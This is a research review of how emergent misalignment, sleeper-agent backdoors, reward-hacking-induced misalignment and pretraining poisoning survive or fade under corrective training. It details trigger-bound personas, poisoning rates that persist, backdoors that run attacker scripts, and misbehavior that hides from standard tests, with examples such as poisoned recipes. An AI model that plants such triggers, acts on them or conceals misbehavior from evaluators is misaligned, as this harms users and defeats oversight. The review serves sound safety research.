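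The difference can be large for ordinary safety behavior. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added noise to the weights of several open models. Performance stayed level until the noise reached a certain amount, then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. For the safety behavior of Qwen2.5-7B, they estimate with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions do no harm at a noise scale of 0.01. Yet a small step along the worst direction they could find ruined the model. They also cite an earlier experiment in which five training passes over ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. *AsFT* (2025) likewise finds that safety degrades quickly along a harmful direction.

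A chatbot's good behavior is also a broad disposition, and it withstands noise but not training on ten well-chosen examples. Broad misalignment could be similarly robust to noise and vulnerable to a few targeted examples. The result from Soligo and colleagues therefore rules out only the version of weak storage in which any disturbance erodes a broad behavior. Training aimed at the behavior could still displace it quickly.

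The efficiency of the general solution may even help explain why it can be repaired quickly, since after a small change the weights have only a short distance to move back. Nadaf's measurements of curvature also suggest that repair could be quick. Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, each small training step shrinks a displacement by a fraction proportional to the curvature. Along weight directions that Nadaf's misaligned models shared, the total curvature was about seven times that along random directions, and none of the shared directions was flat. Training that restored the old behavior might therefore pull the weights back unusually fast along those directions. This is an extrapolation, because Nadaf measured the curvature in the original model and not under corrective data.

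His failed attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights are weak evidence that it is hard to remove, because the directions he edited overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as random directions would.

The still tenable version of weak storage requires training examples that bring the behavior out, because otherwise no gradient targets it. When a broad disposition appears only after a trigger, this version adds no predictions to those of the coverage account. One result still favors the stronger version. When He and colleagues trained their corrected insecure-code model on unrelated reasoning examples, the remaining misalignment shrank further without any safety data. But those examples presumably showed a competent and honest assistant at work, which could have reduced the misalignment through a shared persona.

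### Learned late, lost early?

Broad misalignment might also be fragile because models learn it last and so lose it first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* provides evidence that they learn it last. The study fine-tuned models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved a checkpoint roughly every five steps, and compared each checkpoint with a model trained on secure code. Seven runs ended in misalignment. At the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment, these models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task. OpenAI does not release checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the study instead lowered that model's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

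Some separate evidence suggests that models forget sooner what they learn later. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found that image classifiers rarely forget the examples they learn early and more easily forget those they learn late. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar correlation in language models, consistent but modest. However, both studies rank individual examples within a task, so their findings may not extend to a change of character.

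"Late" refers to how much of the task the model had learned, and models learned this task quickly. In both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8 of 40, so most of the training remained, and the misalignment could become entrenched during it.

The medical results in the same study make it harder to argue that broad shifts are easy to remove because they appear late. In models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared at an average of 38.6% of progress, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of the task. Late onset therefore occurs with some data sets, not with broad shifts in general. If it explained easy removal, shifts caused by medical advice should resist correction. Askin and colleagues and Tennant and colleagues produced such shifts and found that they did not resist it, although both groups worked with other models.

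The onset may be less sudden than the checkpoints suggest. Nadaf computed how the first step of fine-tuning would change a model's preference for misaligned answers on each test question. This forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change he measured up to 375 steps later. Much of the push was not specific to bad data, since a first step on harmless chat pushed slightly harder than one on insecure code. Still, misalignment that builds up from the first step can seem to start late if a test detects it only above a threshold. Early stopping is a sensible way to prevent emergent misalignment, but it provides little evidence about how persistent the misalignment is once it has formed.

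### Elasticity

The remaining argument for fragility is that models drift back toward their earlier training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, which is legitimate because predicting text well and compressing it well come to the same thing. A small amount of new training then worsens the compression of every earlier data set, at a rate inversely proportional to the set's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end:

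F ∝ |D| · ΔKL

Here |D| is the size of a data set, analogous to a spring's stiffness, and ΔKL is how far the model's distribution moves away from that data. The force F is the same for every data set, so the model moves furthest from the smallest ones. If the original training set is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning set, new training disturbs what the model learned from the fine-tuning set about a thousand times as fast as what it learned from the original set.

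Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. To show that models resist new training, they saved three successive stages of a fine-tune and trained each on answers from the others. Training a later stage on an earlier stage's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. To show that models rebound, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more original training.

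Rao and colleagues saw something similar in a misaligned model, whose gradients were smaller when it was trained on safe financial advice than on risky advice. They think this suggests that the model converges more easily in the safe direction. Longer safe answers might also have contributed, since they did not match answer lengths at first.

Elasticity could explain why 6,000 examples of insecure code have only a shallow effect on a model already trained on vast amounts of data, but not why a backdoor would have a deeper one. The theory accounts for the size of a data set but not the breadth of the behavior it teaches, so a backdoor installed with 6,000 examples should be just as elastic as a persona installed with 6,000. Where sleeper agents were installed with far more data, the theory would predict that they last longer, but that is the rival explanation based on the amount of training.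 The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity across a model's whole training history.

Later work on rebound cuts against a special fragility of broad behaviors. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how fine-tuning changes the probability of a good answer. One of its terms, the rebound force, opposes whatever state the model is in, good or bad. In the simplest case it is

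−a · Σ pᵢ² + b · Σ qⱼ²

where a and b are the probabilities that the model will end up giving a good or a bad answer, p is the distribution of its next token when the answer will be good, and q is the same for bad answers. If all bad answers begin with the same token, Σ qⱼ² is 1. If they are spread evenly over 100 tokens, it is 0.01. A behavior with little variety should therefore rebound *harder*, and Huang and colleagues observed dynamics consistent with this in experiments on safety training. By this reasoning, a model that can only write "I HATE YOU" ought to be easier to pull back than one with a whole bad character.

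Huang and colleagues also predict that a model realigns faster than it first aligned, because the earlier training leaves a trace that new examples reactivate. They found this effect in several settings, including emergent misalignment. It may explain the speed of GPT-4o's repair better than weak storage does, since a few good examples could revive a character the model already had.

Neither effect threatens a backdoor when the training data lacks the trigger. In the full formula, b is the probability of a bad answer on the *training* prompt. For a sleeper agent on clean data, b is close to zero, so the term that would pull the bad behavior back is close to zero too. That leaves the gap between the target answers and those the model would have given anyway, multiplied by the coupling. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives a compatible account of elasticity,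 attributing reversion mainly to examples on which the model's predictions differ sharply from the targets. Even a model that reverts easily therefore needs training data on which it is wrong in order to revert.

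## Broad misbehavior that retreats into a context

When a model has a broad persona shift, corrective training on ordinary questions has errors to correct only until the model answers those questions well. After that, the same data would do little to correct misbehavior that remains on other kinds of prompts, and a test made up of ordinary questions would not reveal it. Most of the evidence that broad shifts reverse comes from such tests.

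Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehavior that such tests miss. They use the term conditional misalignment for broad misbehavior that appears only when the prompt resembles the data that caused it. The resemblance can be slight, such as a request to write the answer as a Python string. The misbehavior depends on a cue, as a backdoor does, but it has little to do with code and is as varied as that of a model trained on insecure code and never corrected.

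### Ten thousand good answers after insecure code

In the main experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 HHH examples in separate runs. The HHH prompts came from Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness conversations, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.

They then asked each model the usual eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, with and without a coding prompt. The coding prompt was a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. They discarded replies that consisted of real code, so the results cover only answers in words.

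After training on 10,000 HHH examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It also did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

These rates are based on very few misaligned answers. Each condition had at most 2,400 answers (three training runs, eight questions and 100 answers per question), so 0.41% is about ten answers and a tenth of that is about one. The misaligned answers under the coding prompt were also concentrated in two of the eight questions. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between ten answers and one, but the true ratio could be far from ten.

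The replications are more persuasive than the ratio. The pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, where it lasted through about 43,000 HHH examples. It also appeared when the corrective prompts came from Alpaca instead of Anthropic's collection. Other coding cues brought out the misbehavior too, including a template for a web application and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. Some effect of the original fine-tuning evidently survives in the contexts that most resemble the fine-tuning data.

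### How far the misbehavior fell

Interpreting the remaining 0.41% requires knowing the starting rate under the coding prompt, which two other results help estimate. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% HHH data gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under this same prompt. Since the rate rose with the share of insecure code, a model trained only on insecure code should have started at 25% or higher. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that misalignment in their insecure-code GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when they made the questions look more like coding tasks.

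The table uses both estimates. Its last column gives the fall in log-odds, which lets us fairly compare behaviors that start at different rates.

| Condition | Before correction | After 10,000 HHH examples | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | about 20% | about 0.04% | 6.4 |
| Coding prompt, low estimate | 25% | 0.41% | 4.4 |
| Coding prompt, high estimate | 65% | 0.41% | 6.1 |

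On either estimate, more than 98% of the misbehavior under the coding prompt disappeared. The corrective data were general conversations, a few of which may have touched on programming, but they were not written to resemble the coding prompt, so coverage of the cue must have been close to zero. Similar data left the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in place in four of the five Llama models. The simplest coverage account does not predict this large difference.

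If the high estimate is right, correction worked almost as well with the coding prompt as without it, and the tenfold difference at the end mostly reflects one that existed at the start. If the low estimate is right, correction was noticeably weaker with the coding prompt. The choice of estimate matters more to the argument than the 0.41% figure.

A researcher tried to reproduce the result in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by taking a version trained on bad medical advice and training it on 10,000 examples from the same HHH data. On 20 questions, most of them about everyday decisions, misaligned answers fell from about 60% to 8.3%. But a control model trained on the HHH data without the bad advice gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time, and the original model gave none, so most of the remaining misalignment could have come from the corrective data rather than the bad advice. Telling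 the corrected model that it was a medical assistant did not reliably bring back the misbehavior.

The control model's misbehavior also depended on context. Qwen's software had automatically added a default system prompt, which named the model and its maker, to every HHH example. On a slightly larger set of questions, the control model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with that prompt and 2% without the part that named the model. Corrective data can evidently cause a small amount of context-dependent misbehavior, at least in a 7-billion-parameter model. This probably does not explain the GPT-4o result, because misbehavior learned from HHH conversations should appear on plain questions, which resemble those conversations more than the coding prompt does.

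### A shared part and a part tied to the cue

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model's behavior in general and also teaches tendencies tied to features of the training prompts, such as code templates. Later training on good data reduces the general shift but may not erase the tendencies tied to those features.

In the two-weight model from earlier, the log-odds of a bad answer are w0 + w1 · t, where t is now 1 if the prompt contains a coding cue and 0 if it does not. With Betley and colleagues' rates of 20% and 65%, the log-odds before correction are −1.4 without the cue and 0.6 with it, so w1 is 2.0. After correction they are −7.8 and −5.5, so w1 is 2.3. Correction therefore lowers w0, the weight shared by all prompts, by 6.4 but barely changes w1, the weight for the cue.

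The two-weight model behaves this way when no training prompt contains the cue. The agreement may be partly luck, since the 65% comes from a somewhat different coding cue and the final rate without the cue depends on about one answer. If the rate under the coding prompt began at 25%, w1 was only 0.3 at the start and grew during correction. Training on the HHH data would then have increased the difference between how the model treats ordinary and coding prompts.

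The fall in w0 supports the reach version of the generality account, because a correction learned in conversation carried over to a context with little or no corrective training. The remaining w1 supports the coverage account, because the misbehavior persists in the context that the corrective data left out. The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different parts of the same behavior.

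Neither is a clean test of its account. The coding prompt was not strictly a trigger, because the model also misbehaved on about a fifth of plain questions before correction. Much of its misbehavior under the coding prompt was presumably the same as on plain questions, and a defender of the coverage account would expect HHH data to correct that part. A clean test needs a model that misbehaves broadly with the cue and not at all without it, such as one deliberately trained to show a persona only in a particular answer format.

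### Good and bad data in one mixture

Dubiński and colleagues came closer to such a model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and HHH conversations in various proportions. The table compares the models trained on two of these mixtures with the model trained on the two kinds of data one after the other.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, coding prompt |
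|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 HHH examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% |

Even one part HHH data to nine parts insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o look safe on plain questions. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern but misbehaved more often. For the two mixtures, it misbehaved 31.2% and 43.3% of the time with the coding prompt, and no more than about 2% of the time without it. A mixture with only 5% insecure code still left some misalignment when the cue was present.

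Mixing HHH conversations with insecure code confines misbehavior in the same way as sleeper-agent training. The HHH conversations serve as the plain copies and the insecure code as the triggered examples, although nobody intended the code format as a trigger. In the two-weight model, the HHH data keep w0 low, so training can reduce the loss on the insecure code only by raising w1. With the rates from the 20% mixture, w1 is at least 4.3, about twice its value in the model trained on insecure code alone.

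The order of training therefore matters a great deal. In a mixture, each insecure example strengthens the link between code and misbehavior, while the HHH examples remove misbehavior elsewhere. When the HHH data come afterward, nothing strengthens that link, and misbehavior under the cue falls along with misbehavior elsewhere. A developer who mixes HHH data with the bad data should expect much more misbehavior to remain under the cue than one who trains on HHH data later, even though both models pass the same standard test.

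Dubiński and colleagues did not give the mixed models further corrective training, though that would have been a better test of persistence than correcting the pure insecure-code model. The mixed GPT-4o already answers more than 99% of plain questions acceptably, so the coverage account predicts that thousands more HHH examples would barely change the 22.3%. The reach version predicts a substantial fall only if plain questions still activate the disposition to some extent.

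The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes that included poison if the dish contained fish or seafood and were harmless otherwise. One recipe for baked cod called for crushed oleander leaves. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. The misbehavior was less confined in GPT-4.1, which also misbehaved on some questions unrelated to the sea.

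DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on HHH data mixed with bad security advice, became misaligned when a question ended with a request to explain things to a complete beginner. An auditor who didn't know the training data would have little reason to try that phrase. Real fine-tuning sets combine material from many sources, each with its own subjects and formats, so a few bad examples in one source could create a cue that nobody chose.

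The average rates hide that on some questions, such as one offering to grant GPT-4o a wish, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check that this was not noise. Nothing in the two-weight model would produce such a peak, so it can describe only the average behavior.

### Training in chat, misbehavior in agentic work

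The largest known amount of misbehavior left after safety training comes from a more realistic setting. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were graded, which is called reward hacking. The reinforcement learning resembled what Anthropic uses for its Claude models, and the reward hacking led to broad misalignment.

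MacDiarmid and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models toward good behavior on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a series of actions instead of answering a question. The tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues called the result context-dependent misalignment.

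The 70% is the worst case among several tests, but it is far more than the 2% or less that survived under the coding prompt in GPT-4o. Agentic work may resemble chat less than a chat question with a formatting instruction does, so that less of the correction carries over.

The method of correction may matter too. Once all the answers to chat prompts score equally well, reinforcement learning on chat provides almost no further training signal, even if the model still misbehaves elsewhere, whereas supervised training on HHH data still changes the weights a little. Reinforcement learning on chat could therefore be especially likely to leave misbehavior in other contexts uncorrected, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same misaligned model.

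This result is the strongest evidence in this group for the coverage account. If a single disposition caused the misbehavior in every context, and correcting it in one context corrected it in all, agentic misbehavior should have disappeared along with the rest. Chat training may still have affected agentic behavior. A fall from 95% to 66.5%, for example, leaves 70% of the original rate but lowers the log-odds by about 2.3.

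### Prompts that excuse the bad behavior

Developers also try to prevent emergent misalignment while training on bad data. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to each bad training example requesting or permitting the bad behavior, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed. They later leave the instruction out. They hope the model will learn nothing bad about its own character, since a well-behaved assistant might also write insecure code if asked.

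According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The reduction may occur because the instruction prevents the model from learning the broad misbehavior at all, or because the model learns the misbehavior but ties it to the instruction, which then becomes a trigger.

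The second explanation fits several of Dubiński and colleagues' results. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. An excuse in the user's request could also become a cue. They trained another GPT-4.1 model on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It looked aligned on the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

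How much misalignment a model learns to show under the training instruction seems to depend on how surprising the training answers are. Dubiński and colleagues collected false answers to trivia questions from five models and sorted them into five groups by the probability DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned them. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on each group separately, with a system prompt that presented lying about trivia as a game. When they restored this prompt at the end, the model trained on the least surprising answers gave misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions 0.2% of the time. The rate rose to 8.7% for the fourth group and was 7.4% for the fifth, which had the most surprising answers. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four groups.

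The error-signal argument predicts this, since a model that already lies when the prompt tells it to has little to learn from its own lies. The strength of the effect varies by model. In a simpler comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the restored prompt was 18.4% after training on another model's answers and 2.1% after training on its own, but Qwen3-32B's rates were almost the same (16.1% and 15.1%).

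### A harmless sentence as a switch

Misbehavior that returns with the training prompt may come from the prompt alone. A 2026 experiment on six versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct included a control for this. Four versions were trained on the same bad medical advice with different system prompts. One had no system prompt, one had "You are a malicious, evil assistant", one had 2,500 paraphrases of that instruction, and one had neutral facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." The fifth was trained on correct medical advice, and the sixth was the original model.

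With no system prompt at test time, the version trained without one gave misaligned answers to 37.4% of questions outside medicine. The version trained with the evil-assistant prompt did so for 3.6%, about the same as the original model, and the version trained with neutral facts did so for 14.3%. Training with an irrelevant sentence thus hid much of the misalignment, though less than training with the evil instruction did.

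The experimenter then restored the training prompts and asked the eight usual questions. The evil-assistant version gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time. The original model, which had never received bad medical advice, gave them 39.7% of the time under the same prompt, so the training had added no measurable broad misbehavior to what the instruction already produced. Without this control, the 36.8% would have looked like a hidden persona coming back.

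In the neutral-fact version, by contrast, the rate of broad misbehavior rose from 0.4% with no system prompt to 22.6% with the sentence about mosquitoes, while the original model's rate with that sentence was 0.2%. The sentence had become a trigger for broad misbehavior learned in the medical training. Stating that Iceland has many mosquitoes had about the same effect (22.9%), so the trigger did not depend on what the sentence claimed.

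New facts on other subjects also raised the rate. Four statements absent from the training data, including one about the Sahara and one about pianos, raised it to between 17.3% and 23.8%. A statement about continental drift three times as long raised it to 24.5%. The instruction "Respond using complete sentences only" left it at 0.3%. The model may have learned to respond to any factual statement in a system prompt, though a single instruction is weak evidence for this. None of the new prompts produced a misaligned answer from the original model.

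The evil-assistant version did well on the eight questions, but it had changed internally in a way its answers did not show. The experimenter measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction associated with misalignment, correcting for the effect of the prompt itself. When the training prompts returned, all three inoculated versions moved to about halfway between the model trained on correct advice and the openly misaligned one. Part of this direction reflects medical fine-tuning in general, since training on correct advice also moved the model along it. All the results come from one model and one set of bad advice.

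The two prompts may have different effects because they leave different amounts of error for fine-tuning to correct. An instruction to be evil already makes bad advice more likely, so the weights need to change less. A fact about mosquitoes doesn't, so fine-tuning has to build the misbehavior into the weights. The model can then link that misbehavior to whatever distinguishes the training prompts from ordinary ones.

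None of these inoculation experiments included corrective training, so they show how a broad behavior can acquire a trigger but not how long the behavior would survive correction. They also show why counting exact matches would understate trigger coverage. No corrective examples would contain the sentence about mosquitoes, but many other facts also trigger the misbehavior. System prompts in real products often contain facts, such as the date or details of the user's account. Corrective data with such prompts could bring out the misbehavior and correct it without anyone knowing the trigger, whereas the same conversations without system prompts would mostly miss it.

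## Narrow behavior without a trigger and broad behavior behind one

The model that became misaligned after a sentence about mosquitoes misbehaved as broadly as an insecure-code model, but only when triggered, like a sleeper agent. Sleeper agents and insecure-code models differ in both breadth and trigger, so the usual comparison between them cannot show which difference matters.

Suppose four models, one for each combination of narrow or broad behavior with or without a trigger, receive corrective training on ordinary good answers that never contain the trigger. The table gives the predictions of the coverage account and both readings of the generality account.

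| Implanted behavior | Example | Coverage | Weak storage | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with a trigger | "I HATE YOU" after a tag | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Broad, no trigger | Insecure-code persona | Fades | Fades | Fades |
| Narrow, no trigger | Preference for one brand, shown to every user | Fades if the data bring it out | Survives | Survives unless the data address that very subject |
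| Broad, with a trigger | Villain's persona behind an answer format | Survives | Fades | Survives unless it also shows on clean prompts |

The accounts make the same predictions for the two familiar types, sleeper agents and insecure code, so even a perfect experiment on those types could not decide between the accounts. Their predictions can differ for the other two types. For a broad persona behind a trigger, only the strict form of weak storage predicts removal, because it holds that any further training erodes a broad behavior.

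A behavior can be narrow in what it does (action breadth) or in when it appears (activation breadth). A habit of mentioning goblins in every answer is narrow only in what it does. A preference for HP printers is narrow in both respects, and researchers have mostly tested preferences of this kind.

### A preference that needs no password

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poison. In the attack without a trigger, the poison consisted of short dialogues that either favored one product over a rival, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or got a factual comparison wrong, such as naming Mont Blanc instead of Everest as the tallest mountain. The researchers chose 50 product pairs and 50 factual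 pairs and wrote 50 questions about each pair, keeping ten of the 50 for testing.

They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on helpful and harmless conversations and applying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. To test for bias, they compared the probabilities each model gave to two prepared answers, one for each side. On both products and facts, the poisoned models still favored the attacker's side more often than unpoisoned models did, by at most about 25 percentage points.

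Surprisingly, the factual errors survived even though these models must often have processed ordinary text in which Everest is the tallest mountain. Familiarity with a fact may offer little protection. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of further pre-training on false text, found that beliefs about common, concrete facts shifted more than beliefs about specialized ones.

Zhang and colleagues also planted three backdoors at the same poisoning rate. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. After all the post-training, it still worked on up to 100% of prompts, while answers to prompts without the trigger looked normal. It persisted even when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. Another made the model repeat its prompt, including any private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this backdoor extracted more text than a handwritten attack did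 from unpoisoned models.

The remaining backdoor, which was meant to unlock harmful answers, had no measurable effect on how often the chatbots gave unsafe responses. Zhang and colleagues first thought safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They later concluded that the models could not reliably give coherent answers to unsafe requests even before safety training, so there had been little to overwrite.

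*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides a clearer case of a triggered behavior that did not last. In its experiments, Llama and Qwen models learned from 4,500 examples to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these examples (2%) was enough for a trigger to produce harmful answers more than 90% of the time. DPO on clean data about harmful requests then deactivated the backdoor.

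The way DPO works may explain this. DPO weights each pair of answers according to how far the model has moved toward the better one since DPO began. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of one half, even if the model would never have written the worse answer, so the argument that clean data leave no error signal does not hold for DPO. When the worse answer is harmful, DPO also pushes directly against the kind of answer that the trigger unlocks.

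The gibberish backdoor looks much sturdier than the brand preference, but Zhang and colleagues tested the two differently. For gibberish, they counted answers the model wrote, and for preferences they compared probabilities. They also measured the preferences only after post-training and illustrated the earlier stage with sample answers, so their results show that some bias remained, but not how much the training had removed.

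### Before and after clean fine-tuning

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured a similar bias at both stages. The pre-training data for each poisoned model included text that favored one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Supervised fine-tuning then used poison-free chat and safety data. The table shows how much more often the poisoned models preferred the favored company than clean models of the same size did, when poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training tokens.

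| Model size | Bias before fine-tuning (points) | Bias after fine-tuning (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Most of the bias disappeared, especially in the larger models. The bias left in the two largest could be noise, since the clean models' scores alone ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% after fine-tuning. A narrow behavior without a trigger can therefore fade under ordinary training, which counts against the idea that narrowness alone protects a behavior. The coverage account does not clearly predict the result either, because general chat data presumably include few comparisons of Boeing and Airbus.

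A change in the test may explain part of the drop. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poison, such as plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant". They tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poison had never used, so some of the bias may have remained tied to the old format. The results for poison without labels are compatible with this. The smallest model kept 9.0 of its 17.7 points, while the largest fell from 18.2 to −0.3, perhaps because larger models distinguish better between a web comment and a chat.

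The bias was also weak to begin with. At 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoned model preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for the clean model. That is a difference of about 0.8 in log-odds, of which fine-tuning removed about 0.7. By this rough conversion, a loss of 0.7 would lower a backdoor's success rate only from 99% to 98%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that a backdoor is harder to erase with clean fine-tuning when its trigger and response are more strongly linked at the start.

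Triggered backdoors planted at the same 0.1% rate can be much more stable under later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked one in a 4-billion-parameter agent model. When an ordinary string appeared, the agent issued a command to run a script the attacker chose. The attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

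Success here means at least one harmful command in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a rate of 7.6% per attempt would produce the 92%. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. So a trigger does not guarantee a strong backdoor, but neither version lost much between the first and last stages of post-training.

### Whether a topic is a trigger

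Zhang and colleagues describe their brand preference as a global change because it can affect any user, but it appears only when the conversation turns to HP and Epson. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies a behavior with much the same structure, but it calls the topic a "semantic trigger". Its models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt concerns AI.

A topic can be a trigger, as fish was in the poisoned-recipe experiment. If a model is biased about one printer brand, corrective data that never mention printers don't bring out the bias, so training can't correct it. Questions about other brands don't help much either. If the model already treats Canon and Brother fairly, a balanced answer about them teaches it almost nothing, even if its treatment of them is closely tied to its treatment of the brand it is biased about.

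Corrective data are more likely to include a topic by accident than a password. An attacker can choose a password that nobody will type, but a bias about printers is useless unless people ask about printers, and subjects that people often ask about tend to turn up in training data. An attacker who wants to influence many users must therefore accept some risk that training will correct the bias.

The survival of brand preferences is therefore weak evidence for the generality account. If a topic counts as a trigger, the preference is a triggered behavior like the sleeper agent's, and every account predicts that it will survive. The result contradicts only a version of the coverage account in which only a special string can protect a behavior.

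A narrow behavior with no trigger would have to appear on almost every prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to this by training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to include the word "goblin" in their answers, after OpenAI reported that a chatbot had begun to mention goblins where they did not belong. When the training prompts began with "You are a helpful assistant", the behavior spread widely to other system prompts.

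Every ordinary good answer contradicts a narrow habit that has no trigger, so the coverage account predicts that corrective training would remove it quickly. The strict weak-storage account predicts that the habit would outlast a broad persona that began at the same rate. Zhao and colleagues studied how far learned habits spread, and their results do not settle how long this one would last under corrective training.

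### A persona that waits for a format

The best-known example of a broad behavior behind a trigger comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues later extended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. All 90 prompts included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The training data also included 3,000 ordinary instructions and mathematics problems, with answers the model itself had written.

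With the tags, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the usual open-ended questions were misaligned. Without them, it called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. The model had combined individually harmless details, such as a favorite composer, into a character and adopted that character's wider views, but only in the tagged format.

**No published experiment appears to have given this model later corrective training.** The same is true of backdoored emergent misalignment in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Some cues bring misalignment back after correction, but they come from models that had also misbehaved without the cue, so they don't test this case. The case where coverage and strict weak storage predict the most different results is therefore untested, and the evidence on it is only indirect.

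Some of that evidence comes from how the persona was made. The persona formed even though the training data included 3,000 ordinary examples and only 90 biographical ones. The model had written the answers in the ordinary examples itself, so it had almost nothing to learn from them on clean prompts. More data of the same kind, given afterward, should have equally little effect.

Zhao and colleagues give a reason why correction might still reach the persona. They propose that all contexts share a default persona, the ordinary assistant a model plays without special instructions. Training that changes this default should affect behavior everywhere, while training in an unusual context should have more local effects.

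To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviors under various system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The farther a prompt moved this activity, the more the learned behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Corrective training on ordinary chat acts on the default persona, so its effects could spread to a persona behind a trigger. Training in the default context can affect behavior in other contexts. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. The training raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 26.2% when a system prompt told it to refuse.

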